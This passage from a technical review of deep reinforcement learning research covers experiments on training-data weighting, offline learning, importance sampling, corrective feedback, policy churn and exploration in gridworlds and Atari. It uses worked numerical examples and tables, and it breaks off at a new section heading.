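The researchers used eight problems small enough to solve exactly. Four are gridworlds of 16 by 16 or 64 by 64 cells with random walls, where the agent has a 5% chance of moving in the wrong direction. In some of them the agent perceives each cell as a vector of random numbers, which makes different cells hard to tell apart. The other problems are a pendulum, a car that has to rock its way up a hill, a random graph of 256 states, and a "cliffwalk", in which each action either advances the agent by one state or sends it back to the start. An agent acting at random in the cliffwalk visits each state half as often as the one before, so in a chain of ten states it would collect 512 times as much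 data from the first state as from the last.

Fu and colleagues compared these weightings:

| Weighting | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally to every state-action pair |
| On-policy | To the pairs that the current policy visits |
| Optimal | To the pairs that the best policy visits |
| Random | To the pairs that an agent acting at random visits |
| Prioritised | To the pairs whose estimates are furthest from their targets |
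| Replay | To the visits of all policies so far in training, averaged |
| Recent replay | To the visits of the last ten policies, averaged |

### Divergence was rare, but small networks learned poor values

Fu and colleagues saw divergence, defined as value estimates growing to more than ten times the optimal ones, in 0.9% of experiments. The instability that theorists associate with the deadly triad was therefore rare. A large network can match nearly all of its targets, and the fitting step then does little damage.

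In an appendix, Fu and colleagues go further and argue that estimates cannot grow without limit if the approximator is linear and every pair has some weight. The endless X and Y problem contradicts this claim as stated, because both states get half of the weight and the estimates still grow by 8% each round. The theorem behind the argument assumes that the fitting error stays below a fixed limit, and this assumption fails when estimates diverge.

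Small networks usually converged, but often to values much worse than the best they could represent. The researchers measured this gap by fitting each network directly to the optimal values and comparing the result with what the same network learned by bootstrapping. The gap may arise because a bootstrapping network has to represent every intermediate set of values on the way to the solution, as well as the solution itself. Bigger networks therefore helped both by representing better values and by making those values easier to reach.

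The researchers also tested whether changing targets harm learning. They made the targets change more slowly by blending each new one with the old estimate. For most networks, this only slowed learning, but the two smallest, with 4 and 16 units per layer, ended up slightly better.

### Broad weightings did best when nothing was missing

With exact targets, the uniform, replay and prioritised weightings gave the highest returns at every network size. Returns also tended to rise with the entropy, or spread, of the weighting. On-policy weighting did not give the highest returns, even though it has the best convergence guarantee for linear methods.

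The exact version computes a target for every state-action pair under every weighting. Broad weightings therefore did better because of how they distributed the network's errors among states, not because they provided data on states that the other weightings missed. An exploring agent that covers more of the map could get this benefit as well as the separate benefit of learning about new places.

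Researchers often suspect distribution shift, a change in the training distribution from one round to the next, when deep Q-learning fails. Fu and colleagues measured it by adding up the absolute changes in each state-action pair's share and halving the total, which gives 0 for no change and 1 for a complete change. Prioritised weights shifted most, followed by on-policy weights, while replay weights shifted far less. The amount of shift correlated very little with returns, and prioritised weights did well despite shifting the most.

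That is good evidence against shift as the main cause of failure, but it comes from a handful of weightings that also differ in breadth, so the benefit of breadth could be masking a harmful effect of shift. The link between entropy and returns has the same weakness, since prioritised weights are broad and also emphasise the largest errors.

### Limited samples complicate the picture

Real agents do not get exact targets. To test how much limited data increases the error, Fu and colleagues saved the sequence of value functions from one training run, refitted each step with different amounts of data, and measured the error on the states that the current policy visits. More data reduced the error, as expected. Samples from the replay buffer gave a lower error than samples from the current policy, even though the error was measured on the states that the current policy visits. Apparently, the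 variety of the replay data helped more than the closer match between the current policy's samples and the test states.

Broad weights no longer performed best when the researchers applied them to data from a replay buffer. The table gives the average return as a fraction of an expert's return.

| How the agent weights or selects replayed data | 16 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
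| No adjustment | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| On-policy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Prioritised weights | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Prioritised selection | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial feature matching, weights | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial feature matching, selection | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Uniform weights barely improved on no adjustment, while on-policy weights more than doubled the return of the smaller network. Uniform weights probably helped so little because a buffer contains few examples of rare pairs, so giving those pairs an equal share makes the fit depend heavily on a few noisy samples. The results are averages over only five random seeds, but the gap is large. In these experiments, "broader is better" therefore holds when the agent has exact targets for every pair, but is much less certain when it learns from samples.

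The researchers' own method, adversarial feature matching, uses a second network to find pairs with large errors and give them more weight. To keep the weight from concentrating on a few odd states, they require the weighted average of the Q-network's internal features to stay close to the average over the buffer. The method also raised the returns of a standard algorithm, TD3, on three simulated robots.

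### One number, two decisions

The four-state problem can be worked out by hand to show why an agent with data on every action in every state can still choose badly. Let w be the agent's estimate for action a₁ in state s₁. The estimate for a₁ in s₂ is tied to it and equals 1.25w. Each a₂ estimate has its own parameter, so it matches its target exactly. The target is 30 in s₂, and in s₁ it is the estimated value of s₂ minus a penalty of 10.

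In s₂, the agent chooses the correct action, a₂, only if 1.25w is below 30, so w must be below 24. In s₁, it chooses the correct action, a₁, only if w is above both 20 and 1.25w − 10, so w must be between 20 and 40. Both choices are correct only when w is between 20 and 24.

The true value of a₁ in s₁ is about 100. An agent that estimates this value correctly gets both decisions wrong, because the same parameter then makes its estimate for a₁ in s₂ 125, when the true value is −35. To choose well, the agent must badly misestimate the value of its most valuable action. Average value error would therefore be a poor measure of the quality of this agent's policy.

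These limits on w explain the boundaries given earlier, since w reaches 20, 24 and 40 when s₁ supplies about 48%, 52% and 65% of the a₁ data. Uniform data and data from uniformly random actions can therefore lead to opposite policies. With equal weight on all four state-action pairs, s₁ supplies 50% of the a₁ data, and both decisions are correct. An agent that acts at random takes a₁ in s₁ in half of its episodes, but it reaches s₂ in only about half and takes a₁ there in half of those, so s₁ supplies 66% of the a₁ data and both decisions are wrong.

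Santos and colleagues chose the numbers in this problem to make the effect visible, so the result does not indicate how often a neural network would fail this way.

### Finished datasets and conservative Q-learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Santos and colleagues trained offline versions of DQN and conservative Q-learning (CQL) on datasets from small grids and control tasks. They varied the data's entropy, its coverage, and how closely it resembled what an optimal policy would gather.

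High-entropy datasets generally led to better policies, consistent with the exact experiments of Fu and colleagues. Coverage was especially important for DQN, which could fail on narrow data even when a near-optimal policy had generated it. CQL could work with less coverage if the data came from a good policy. Offline learning worked best when the data had both some variety and some quality.

DQN has trouble with narrow data because its target uses the maximum estimated value over actions, which can pass on an overestimate for an action that the data never include. An agent that explores would eventually try the action, get a lower return than estimated and lower the estimate, but an offline agent can't try the action.

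CQL adds a penalty on high estimates to the usual squared error. In the form that Santos and colleagues use, it minimises the average over the dataset of

[ target − Q(s, a) ]² + k Σ ν(a′ | s) Q(s, a′)

The sum runs over all actions in state s, including those that the dataset lacks. The constant k sets the strength of the penalty, and ν concentrates it on actions whose estimates look too high. In a table, the solution for an action that makes up a share m of the data in its state is

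Q(s, a) = target − kν / 2m

With k = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, the penalty lowers an action's estimated value by 0.05 if the action makes up half of the data, and by 0.5 if it makes up a twentieth. If an action has no data, nothing counters the penalty, so the estimate keeps falling until ν moves to other actions. The agent therefore tends to avoid actions that are rare in the data.

These low estimates are often wrong, but the errors need not spread. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives an idealised example in which the agent has unlimited data and assigns a value of zero to every state-action pair missing from the data. In the five-cell corridor, shortest-path data would give the correct values of 0.9 and 1 for going right in cells 3 and 4. The estimates for going left in those cells would be zero instead of 0.729 and 0.81. These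 two errors don't affect the targets, which use only the highest estimate in each cell. The example works only if the data include the best action in every state they cover. An agent can then have a large value error over the whole map and still follow the best route.

No algorithm can make up for data that do not include the best action. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves this with pairs of problems that differ only in the rewards for actions missing from the dataset. Both problems in a pair produce the same data, so an algorithm cannot distinguish them. If cell 1 of the corridor contained a reward of 5, the shortest-path data would not change. CQL would go to the goal and never find the larger reward, and DQN could find it only through a lucky error.

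### Why full coverage was not enough

Even when Santos and colleagues supplied data on every state-action pair, the agents did not always learn a good policy. When a network shares parameters across states, how often each pair appears also matters. If most of the data come from states far from any good route, the network will fit those states well and the states on good routes less accurately. Data that resemble the optimal policy's visits therefore help, even though their coverage is narrower.

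When outcomes are random, a few samples of a rare state-action pair may also misrepresent its average result. A dataset of fixed size that covers all pairs evenly has fewer samples for the important decisions.

A dataset can even cover too many situations. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, discusses a proof that efficient learning can fail even when the concentrability coefficient is no higher than 16. The failure comes from data on situations that cannot arise in practice. In the tutorial's example, a cleaning robot's dataset includes readings from a shelf the robot could never get onto by itself. These readings make coverage look better but may mislead the agent about the floor.

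A recent test outside gridworlds gives qualified support for the value of coverage. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trains offline agents to schedule jobs and finds that datasets of random schedules can work better than datasets of good ones. To check whether the algorithm simply suited random data, the researchers built datasets that kept much of the structure of the good schedules but added more exploration. The performance gap shrank as coverage rose, regardless of how they obtained the coverage. Some of the new datasets also contained more schedules than the random one, so the researchers describe the result as supporting evidence and do not claim that coverage is the only cause.

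### Importance sampling in four rooms

An experimenter can also fix the data by training several algorithms on the same recorded steps of one agent. Ghiassian and Sutton did this in the 104-cell four-rooms maze. An agent moving at random took 50,000 steps, and 11 algorithms used them to estimate eight value functions, two for each room. Each function gives the value of every cell in a room if the agent takes the shortest path to one hallway, with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9. The correct values range from 1 next to the hallway to 0.48 in a cell eight steps away.

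A random walk is poor evidence about shortest paths, because the walker seldom follows one. Off-policy methods correct for this with the ratios of action probabilities mentioned earlier, a technique called importance sampling. The ratio for one step is

ρ = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π is the target policy and b the behaviour policy. Actions that the target policy favours then count for more, and actions that it never takes count for nothing.

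One path from the top left cell of the upper right room goes two steps right and then six steps down. At each of the first two steps, the target policy goes right or down with probability 1/2 each. After that, it always goes down. The walker takes each of these actions with probability 1/4. The ratios are therefore 2 for the first two steps and 4 for the other six, and their product is the figure mentioned earlier, 2² × 4⁶ = 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

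The target policy follows this path a quarter of the time, while the walker follows it once in 65,536 attempts. Counting each occurrence 16,384 times makes the correction exact on average, since 16,384 / 65,536 = 1/4. But the walker starts from that cell only about 480 times in 50,000 steps, so most runs will not contain the path, and a run that does will get one very large update.

Whether an algorithm multiplies the ratios together depends largely on a setting called λ, which controls how far back the algorithm passes new information. At λ = 0, most methods use each step to update only the state the agent has just left, with a single ratio. At higher settings, a step also updates earlier states, and the ratios along the way multiply. A low λ therefore helps avoid large products, but it usually slows learning because information isn't passed as far back.

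Ghiassian and Sutton also ran the methods on their second task, a harder version in which the walker nearly always goes the same way in four of the cells. It takes each of the other directions there only 1% of the time, so a step down from one of these cells can have a ratio of 100 instead of 4. That raises the largest product by a factor of 25, to about 410,000. The table gives each method's error at its best settings, averaged over the whole run. In the harder version, both the larger ratios and the change in how often the walker visits each cell affect the errors.

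| Methods | How they handle the ratios | Original maze | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy TD | Multiply them in full | About 0.14 | About 0.23 |
| GTD, HTD, TDRC | Multiply them in full, with extra weights for stability | About 0.14 | About 0.23 |
| GTD2, Proximal GTD2 | The same, with a different update | About 0.14 | Above 0.23 |
| Emphatic TD | Also use past ratios to reweight states | Slightly above 0.14 | About 0.45 |
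| Emphatic TD with damping | Shrink the influence of past ratios | About 0.14 | About 0.23 |
| Tree Backup, Vtrace, ABTD | Limit the products | Above 0.14 | About 0.20 |

Tree Backup, Vtrace and ABTD went from being the worst performers to the best. Vtrace caps each ratio at 1 as it passes information back, so the product for the eight-step path is 1 instead of 16,384. Tree Backup replaces the ratios with the target policy's probabilities, which gives a product of 1/4. ABTD limits the products by adjusting λ for each action. These restrictions discard useful information when the ratios are moderate, but prevent very large updates when the ratios are extreme.

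The result also settled whether large ratios cause the trouble attributed to them. In 2018, Ghiassian and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had concretely demonstrated this trouble and it was still a hypothesis.

Methods that are guaranteed to converge did not reliably perform better than off-policy TD, which has no such guarantee. Off-policy TD matched them in the original maze and beat three of them in the harder one. Emphatic TD, whose reweighting stabilises the X and Y problem, did worst in the harder maze. When the researchers computed the values that each method would eventually settle on with λ = 0, emphatic TD had lower error than off-policy TD in both mazes. But it learned too slowly to reach those values in 50,000 steps, because its weights depend on long products of ratios. Damping those products sped up learning, and more extreme ratios required more damping.

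In the earlier comparison by Ghiassian and colleagues, emphatic TD also had the lowest final error in four rooms at λ = 0. They weighted this error by how often the random walker visited each state. GTD had a higher error even though it trains with these same weights. Emphatic TD instead shifts weight towards states that the target policy would reach. The difference was larger in a corridor of eight cells, where the error was about 0.1 for emphatic TD and 0.3 for GTD.

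Bootstrapping may explain this. The values of states further along the target policy's path are used to compute the targets for earlier states, so making them accurate also improves the earlier estimates. Ghiassian and colleagues cite a 2011 example by Kolter in which weighting states by the behaviour policy's visits leads to an arbitrarily bad solution, even though the approximator can represent a good one. Emphatic weights avoid this problem. When λ was 0.9, the methods bootstrapped less and all performed about equally well.

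### What fixed data leave out

Fixing the data makes causes easier to identify, but it removes parts of the problem that a real agent faces. The exact experiments of Fu and colleagues include every state, so they cannot show what a network does in a state missing from its training data. The four-rooms comparison covers the values of fixed policies, so its agents never use those values to choose actions. None of these experiments tests whether a policy still works after the walls, goal or starting room change.

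The largest omission in these experiments is the feedback between the agent's behaviour and its training data. Santos and colleagues included this feedback in the four-state problem by letting the agent gather its own data with an ε-greedy policy. With a small replay buffer, the agent's decisions oscillated instead of settling.

Suppose ε is 0.1, so the agent takes each action it does not prefer 5% of the time. It gathers plenty of data with its current policy, discards all older data, and refits its estimates.

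| Decisions while gathering data | Share of a₁ data from s₁ | New estimate w | New decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 99.7% | 101 | Both wrong |
| Both wrong | 5% | −24 | Right in s₂ only |
| Right in s₂ only | 51% | 23.6 | Both right |

The last row leads back to the first, and the cycle repeats. An agent that acts correctly in both states almost never takes a₁ in s₂, so its data no longer keep the shared parameter w low. The parameter then rises to its true value for s₁, and the agent chooses the wrong action in both states. The new policy constantly takes a₁ in s₂, which pushes w far too low.

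A larger buffer slows the swings because it mixes data from several policies. When the same calculation uses a buffer that never discards data, the share from s₁ rises to about 64% and stays near that level. The agent then alternates between getting one decision right and getting neither right, although it would get both right if the a₁ data were evenly split.

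## Experiments that track an agent learning from its own changing data

When an agent gathers its own data, its current estimates affect the data it learns from next. This feedback can correct mistakes or lead the agent from one mistake to another, as in the four-state problem with a small replay buffer. Several research teams have measured what happens to the agent's values, its policy and the features its network learns during this process.

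### Why visiting a state may not correct its value

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call the helpful form of the loop "corrective feedback". It works best in a bandit, a task that ends after one action. Suppose action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0.3, but the agent estimates B at 0.8. It will keep choosing B, receiving about 0.3 and lowering its estimate, until B looks worse than A. The agent collects the data it most needs because it chooses the action it overestimates. Underestimates are harder to correct, since the agent tries those actions only when it explores.

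Bootstrapping can break this feedback, because the agent may be learning from a wrong target. If it estimates the value of going right in cell 4 of the corridor at 0.5 instead of 1, a thousand updates at cell 3 only bring cell 3's estimate closer to 0.45, half the true value. An agent that stores its values in a table will correct cell 4 as long as it keeps visiting it, but if the cells share parameters, frequent updates elsewhere can undo the correction.

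Kumar and colleagues compared two training runs on a small problem, one with the true values as targets, as in a bandit, and the other with bootstrapped targets. After each round of training, they checked whether errors had grown or shrunk in the states the policy visited most. With true targets, errors tended to shrink in the states it visited more, until the estimates converged at around round 25. With bootstrapped targets, errors tended to grow in those states for long periods, and the agent's return stayed low.

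### The seven-state tree

Kumar and colleagues explain the problem with a small tree. The root leads to two middle states, and each of these leads to two leaves. One action goes left and the other goes right, and the episode ends with a reward at a leaf. The states fall into two groups with similar features, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others in its group. Learning can then go wrong as follows:

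1. The agent walks from the root to a leaf. If it acts at random, it visits the root on every walk, each middle state on half of its walks and each leaf on a quarter.
2. The leaf's target is its reward, which is correct. The targets for the root and the middle state come from estimates further down the tree, which are still wrong.
3. Fitting these wrong targets changes the estimates for other states in the same groups. A leaf whose value was correct can become wrong.
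4. On later walks, that leaf gives the state above it a wrong target, and the error moves back up the tree.

A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Let one leaf be worth 1 and the others 0, with γ = 0.9, so that the middle state above the good leaf is worth 0.9 and the root 0.81. Suppose the root and the good leaf must share a single number w, and every other state has its own parameter. A random walker updates the root four times for each update of that leaf. If the targets were the true values, w would be (4 × 0.81 + 1)/5 = 0.85, a reasonable compromise. With bootstrapping, the root's target is 0.81w, so learning settles where

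w = (4 × 0.81w + 1)/5

which gives w = 0.57. This is lower than both of the true values it stands for. The middle state has its own parameter, but its estimate is still only 0.51. More walks of the same kind would change nothing, whereas updating the root and the leaf equally often would raise w to 0.84.

In the original tree, states in a group have similar but not identical features, so the network can represent better values. Kumar and colleagues show that the network learns these values within a few rounds if the updates start at the leaves and move up towards the root. In that order, each state receives a target that is already correct.

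### How often visits fail to help

In the conference version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues measured the effect in the gridworlds of Fu and colleagues. They trained the network on every transition, weighted by how often the current policy visited it, so missing data could not be the cause. As expected, estimates for frequently visited state-action pairs matched their targets more closely, but the gap between those estimates and the true optimal values often grew. The plotted correlations are at most about 0.0001, so they are stronger evidence that visits failed to reduce errors than that they increased them much.

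The value error fell smoothly in two control runs, one that weighted all pairs equally and one that kept the policy's own weights but replaced the network with a table. The trouble therefore came from combining shared parameters with uneven visits. A five-state example gives exact figures for a policy that takes one of its two actions 99.9% of the time. After one round of training, the value error rose from 0.007177 to 0.007179 with the policy's own weights, but fell by a third with uniform weights.

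Kumar and colleagues also state a theorem about a larger tree with H levels, in which a single action at one leaf earns a reward. It says that the number of rounds Q-learning needs, when weighted by the agent's own visits, grows at least as fast as (1/γ)ᴴ. This would hold even if the agent had every transition and its features could represent the optimal values almost exactly. For a tree with 1,000 levels, γ = 0.99 and at least a 1% chance of each action, they give a figure of about a billion rounds.

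However, the proof in Kumar and colleagues' preprint has a gap. It bounds the size of an inverse matrix by one over the size of the original matrix, but the inverse can be far larger. The same steps would also apply to a table with one entry per pair, yet H rounds are enough for a table because each round makes one more level of the tree correct. The tree is a plausible example of slow learning, but this argument does not prove that the delay is exponential.

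### Reweighting the data

An agent can't give every state-action pair equal weight until it has seen them all, as the same researchers point out in Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020). Their remedy, DisCor (short for distribution correction), instead changes the weights of transitions already in the replay buffer. Transitions with unreliable targets count for less:

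weight of (s, a) ∝ exp( −γ Δ(s′, a′) / τ )

Here Δ(s′, a′) is the estimated error in the value of the next state and action, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, a transition with an estimated error of 2 gets about a sixth of the weight of one with an estimated error of 0.

The true errors are unknown, so a second network learns Δ by bootstrapping. For each pair, this network's target is the gap between the value estimate and the value target, plus γ times the estimated error at the next pair. The final transition of an episode has no next pair, so it gets full weight. Accurate values can then spread backwards from these final transitions, much as they do in the tree when the leaves are updated first.

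In the five-state example, DisCor cut the value error by 93% in one round. It also reduced errors in the gridworlds, although a version that used the true errors did somewhat better. Adding DisCor to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method, raised the success rate by half on a benchmark where one policy had to learn ten simulated robot tasks at once. After 500,000 steps, the agent had made progress on seven of the tasks, compared with three for SAC alone. On standard robot benchmarks that SAC already solved, the methods performed about equally well.

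Prioritised replay did poorly on the harder robot tasks and in gridworlds with sparse rewards. A large gap between estimate and target may mean that the target is wrong, and extra training on a wrong target spreads the error. DisCor avoids this problem, but it can only reweight data the agent has already collected.

### Learning from another agent's data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether an agent can learn as well from another agent's data as from its own. They trained agents in pairs. The active agent plays a game and learns from its replay buffer. The passive agent has the same kind of network with different initial weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but never chooses actions during training. The idea comes from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received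 the same visual input but only the one that controlled its own movement developed normal vision.

The researchers used Double DQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimation, on 57 Atari games. The passive agent generally learned poorly from data that were good enough for the active agent, a result they call the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states the active agent visited. In about 12 games, the passive agent also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

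Ostrovski and colleagues considered three causes: bootstrapping, gaps in the data, and the way networks extend values to actions that rarely appear in it. They changed one part of the set-up at a time, mostly in four games, and tested network size on small control tasks.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Give it the active agent's bootstrapped targets | Gap shrinks only slightly, but the overestimation disappears |
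| Make the active agent act at random more often | Gap shrinks substantially |
| Make the game sometimes repeat the previous action | No substantial change |
| Give the passive agent a larger replay buffer | It falls behind more slowly |
| Update it more often on the same data | It does worse |
| Make 10% to 20% of its data its own | Gap shrinks substantially |
| Make half of its data its own | Gap disappears |
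| Use wider networks | Gap shrinks |
| Use deeper networks | Gap grows |
| Train only its last layer, sharing the rest with the active agent | Gap disappears |

Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem but does not seem to cause it. The most important factor is that the active agent rarely takes the actions whose values the passive agent gets wrong. Suppose the passive agent in the corridor estimates the value of going left in cell 3 at 1.2, which is too high. The active agent has a more accurate estimate and goes left only when it explores, on 5% of its visits with ε = 0.1. If the passive agent stored its values in a table, it would still correct the error from these few examples. In a network, the updates from the other 95% of visits also affect the estimate for going left and can keep it too high.

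Another experiment removed the difference in initial weights. The researchers trained an agent, froze its policy, and continued training a copy of the agent on data from the frozen policy. Although the copy started with good values, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, even when it learned from complete returns, without bootstrapping. The copy still estimated the values of the usual actions accurately, but its estimates for unusual actions drifted until some of those actions looked best.

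### Whether the two results conflict

Kumar and colleagues found that an agent's own data can fail to correct its errors, while Ostrovski and colleagues found that an agent learns badly without such data. The findings are compatible because an agent's own data can be better than another agent's and still be far from ideal. Kumar and colleagues compared the agent's own weighting of a complete set of transitions with better weightings. Ostrovski and colleagues compared the agent's own data with data that another agent had gathered, which lacked the learning agent's mistakes.

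The studies also measured different things. Ostrovski and colleagues measured returns, which can be high even when value errors are large. An agent that tries actions it overestimates can learn to rank actions correctly long before its values are accurate.

Their accounts of bootstrapping seem harder to reconcile, since Kumar and colleagues blame it for the lack of corrective feedback and Ostrovski and colleagues found similar failures without it. But a bandit agent both gathers its own data and learns from true rewards, and losing either advantage can be enough to leave errors uncorrected. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't use true rewards as its targets, and a passive agent trained on complete returns doesn't gather its own data.

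### Policy churn

An agent's policy also changes far faster than you would expect from its returns. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of states in which the highest-valued action changes after an update, by comparing each network with a copy from one update earlier on states from the replay buffer. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. At 9%, ten million updates would change the preferred action in an average state about 900,000 times.

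The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. In small problems such as four rooms, exact methods like value iteration change the preferred action in an average state only about once during training.

Much of the churn does not improve the policy. Late in training, when returns had stopped rising, each update still changed the agent's preferred action in about 5% of states. Some changes are harmless because several actions can be equally good. In an open room, for example, going up and then left often takes as long as going left and then up. Churn fell substantially with a method that widens the gap between the best action and the others.

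Churn also broadens the agent's data. Double DQN still learned well in many games when the researchers set ε to zero after the first 2% of training, because churn kept changing which action the network rated highest. When they also removed this source of variety, by choosing actions with a copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. A copy updated about every 1,000 updates of the main network kept most of the benefit, so the agent needed much less churn than it had.

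Churn stayed high when Schaul and colleagues froze the policy that gathered the data, as in the tandem experiments, so the changing data was not the main cause. It also stayed high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with complete returns. It dropped sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained just a linear layer. They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which each update can affect every state. Churn may help explain why the copied agents in the tandem experiments collapsed, since their preferences kept changing but their data never included the results of acting on those changes.

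Because of churn, a map of an agent's preferred action in every gridworld cell may depend on exactly when the experimenter stops training. Averaging over several late snapshots would show which preferences are stable. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), separates changes in the values from changes in the policy and describes how each leads to more of the other.

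### Lasting effects of early data

Changing data can also affect a network after the data have stopped changing. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such a temporary change transient non-stationarity. Early in training, an agent sees mostly states near its starting point. As its policy improves, the agent reaches new states, and both the policy's true values and the bootstrapped targets change.

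These changes are hard to separate in reinforcement learning, so Igl and colleagues first tested image classification, where they could control the data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes, they altered the data in one of three ways:

- They started with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest.
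- They started with wrong labels and gradually corrected them.
- They did the same, but drew new wrong labels before each pass.

All the networks then trained on the full, correct dataset for the remaining 1,500 passes. Their final accuracy on the training pictures was almost the same as a normally trained network's, but their accuracy on new pictures was considerably lower and did not recover.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses features it has learned if they work reasonably well on new data, even when better ones exist. They call the reused features legacy features. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on correct data, and measured how useful the first features were for the final task. Features that allowed about 60% accuracy did the most harm, while those that allowed only about 30% did little lasting harm, presumably because the network replaced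 them. Legacy features are left over from data that have since changed, whereas policy confounding can arise because an agent keeps following the same policy.

The proposed remedy, iterated relearning (ITER), periodically replaces the agent's network with a fresh one. The new network learns to reproduce the old one's action probabilities and values on current data (distillation) while also training on the task. It therefore takes on the old network's behaviour without training on the same sequence of data. In the picture test, a fresh network trained only on an old network's predictions for the training pictures reached the accuracy on new pictures that the old one had lost.

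ITER also helped PPO agents in Multiroom, a gridworld in which the agent must pass through one to four connected rooms to reach a goal. It helped more in layouts with more rooms. Training and test layouts came from the same very large set, so this result mainly shows faster learning. Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels, gave a more direct test of generalisation. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. ITER raised the average score on new levels across six games. In one of them, Climber, it raised the score on new levels without improving the score on the training levels.

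This fits the idea that changing data damage an agent's features, but does not prove it. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that distillation can improve accuracy on new data even when the training data never changed, so some of ITER's benefit in the games may be unrelated to the agent's early experience. The picture test is better evidence because the researchers caused the damage themselves.

### Loss of plasticity

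A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes less able to learn from new data. One possible cause is that some units stop responding to any input. Igl and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, because networks that began with almost useless features later learned well.

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning is especially prone to plasticity loss, because the agent's changing policy changes its data even when the environment stays the same. The paper's experiment cycles agents through four environments three times. Because the task changes along with the data, the scores cannot show how much plasticity an agent loses through changes in its own policy.

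A tandem experiment could come closer to isolating that effect. The passive agent learns from the changing data of a normal training run without influencing them. An experimenter could give one passive agent the data in their original order and another the same data shuffled, then compare how quickly each learns something new.

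## Experiments that vary exploration and test the agent on new tasks

Changing how an agent explores also changes which states enter its training data. To find out whether this matters, researchers need to measure which states the agent visits during training and how well it performs on tasks it did not train on.

### Where exploration methods take the agent

In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) mapped where four agents went in a four-rooms maze of 50 by 50 cells. The openings between rooms are one cell wide. Each agent observes its coordinates and starts every episode in the top right corner. The maze contains no reward, so an agent's movements depend only on how it explores. All four agents trained with PPO for 2.5 million steps.

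| Method | Source of exploration | Where the agent went |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | Random draws from its action probabilities | Mostly the starting room |
| NoisyNet | Random noise in the network's weights | Often beyond the starting room |
| RND | A bonus for unfamiliar states | Often beyond the starting room |
| Random latent exploration (RLE) | A random bonus that keeps changing | All four rooms, with the widest spread |

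An agent trained with PPO alone stays near the start because its random moves mostly cancel out. After n random moves, it is typically about √n cells from where it started. It therefore needs around 600 moves to get 25 cells away, roughly the width of a room, and it still has to find the opening.

RLE makes one part of the maze temporarily attractive. A fixed random network turns each state s into a vector of four numbers, φ(s), and the agent draws a second random vector, z. The bonus for entering s is their dot product:

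F(s, z) = φ(s) · z

Both vectors have length 1, so the bonus is between −1 and 1. The agent draws a new z every 128 steps. Crossing the maze from corner to corner takes at least 98 moves, so the agent can reach even the furthest cell before the bonus changes. The policy network also receives z as an input, which lets the agent learn different routes for different bonuses.

Reaching distant rooms did not always help the agent find a reward there. When Mahankali and colleagues put a reward of 1 in the bottom left corner, RLE and NoisyNet scored 0.6 on average over five runs, while PPO and RND scored 0, even though RND had often left the starting room in the runs without a reward. The ranking of RLE, NoisyNet and RND is uncertain because there were only five runs and the researchers compared the visit maps by eye, but the contrast between these three methods and PPO alone is much clearer.

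Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO with four different exploration bonuses on MiniGrid tasks, including four rooms, for 40 million steps with five random seeds. To measure coverage, they recorded the share of cells the agent had visited at least once. They also made heatmaps of its visits in separate runs with a fixed layout. The table gives the results for agents that received a compact symbolic description of the cells in view.

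| Bonus | What earns it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State Count | Observations that the agent has rarely seen | Best return in the fewest steps, most even visits |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | Transitions whose outcome a network predicts badly | Similar coverage, but slower |
| Maximum entropy | Keeping the choice of action random | Much needless exploration, or visits confined to some regions |
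| DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") | States that reveal which of ten learned skills the agent is using | Highest coverage in four rooms, but generally the worst return |

DIAYN's result shows why coverage alone is a poor summary of an agent's data. A cell counts as covered after a single visit, so an agent can visit nearly every cell and still have a very uneven training distribution. The heatmaps showed that DIAYN agents often concentrated on corners and other places that were easy to tell apart.

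The ranking also depended on what the agent perceived. When Kayal and colleagues replaced the symbolic descriptions with colour images, counting worked poorly on most tasks because their method for grouping similar images missed important features. With images, maximum entropy got a slightly higher return in four rooms.

Neither study tested its agent on a separate set of tasks. Both studies show that the exploration method can greatly change the data an agent collects, but not whether this change helps the agent with a new task.

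### A small grid with two starting squares

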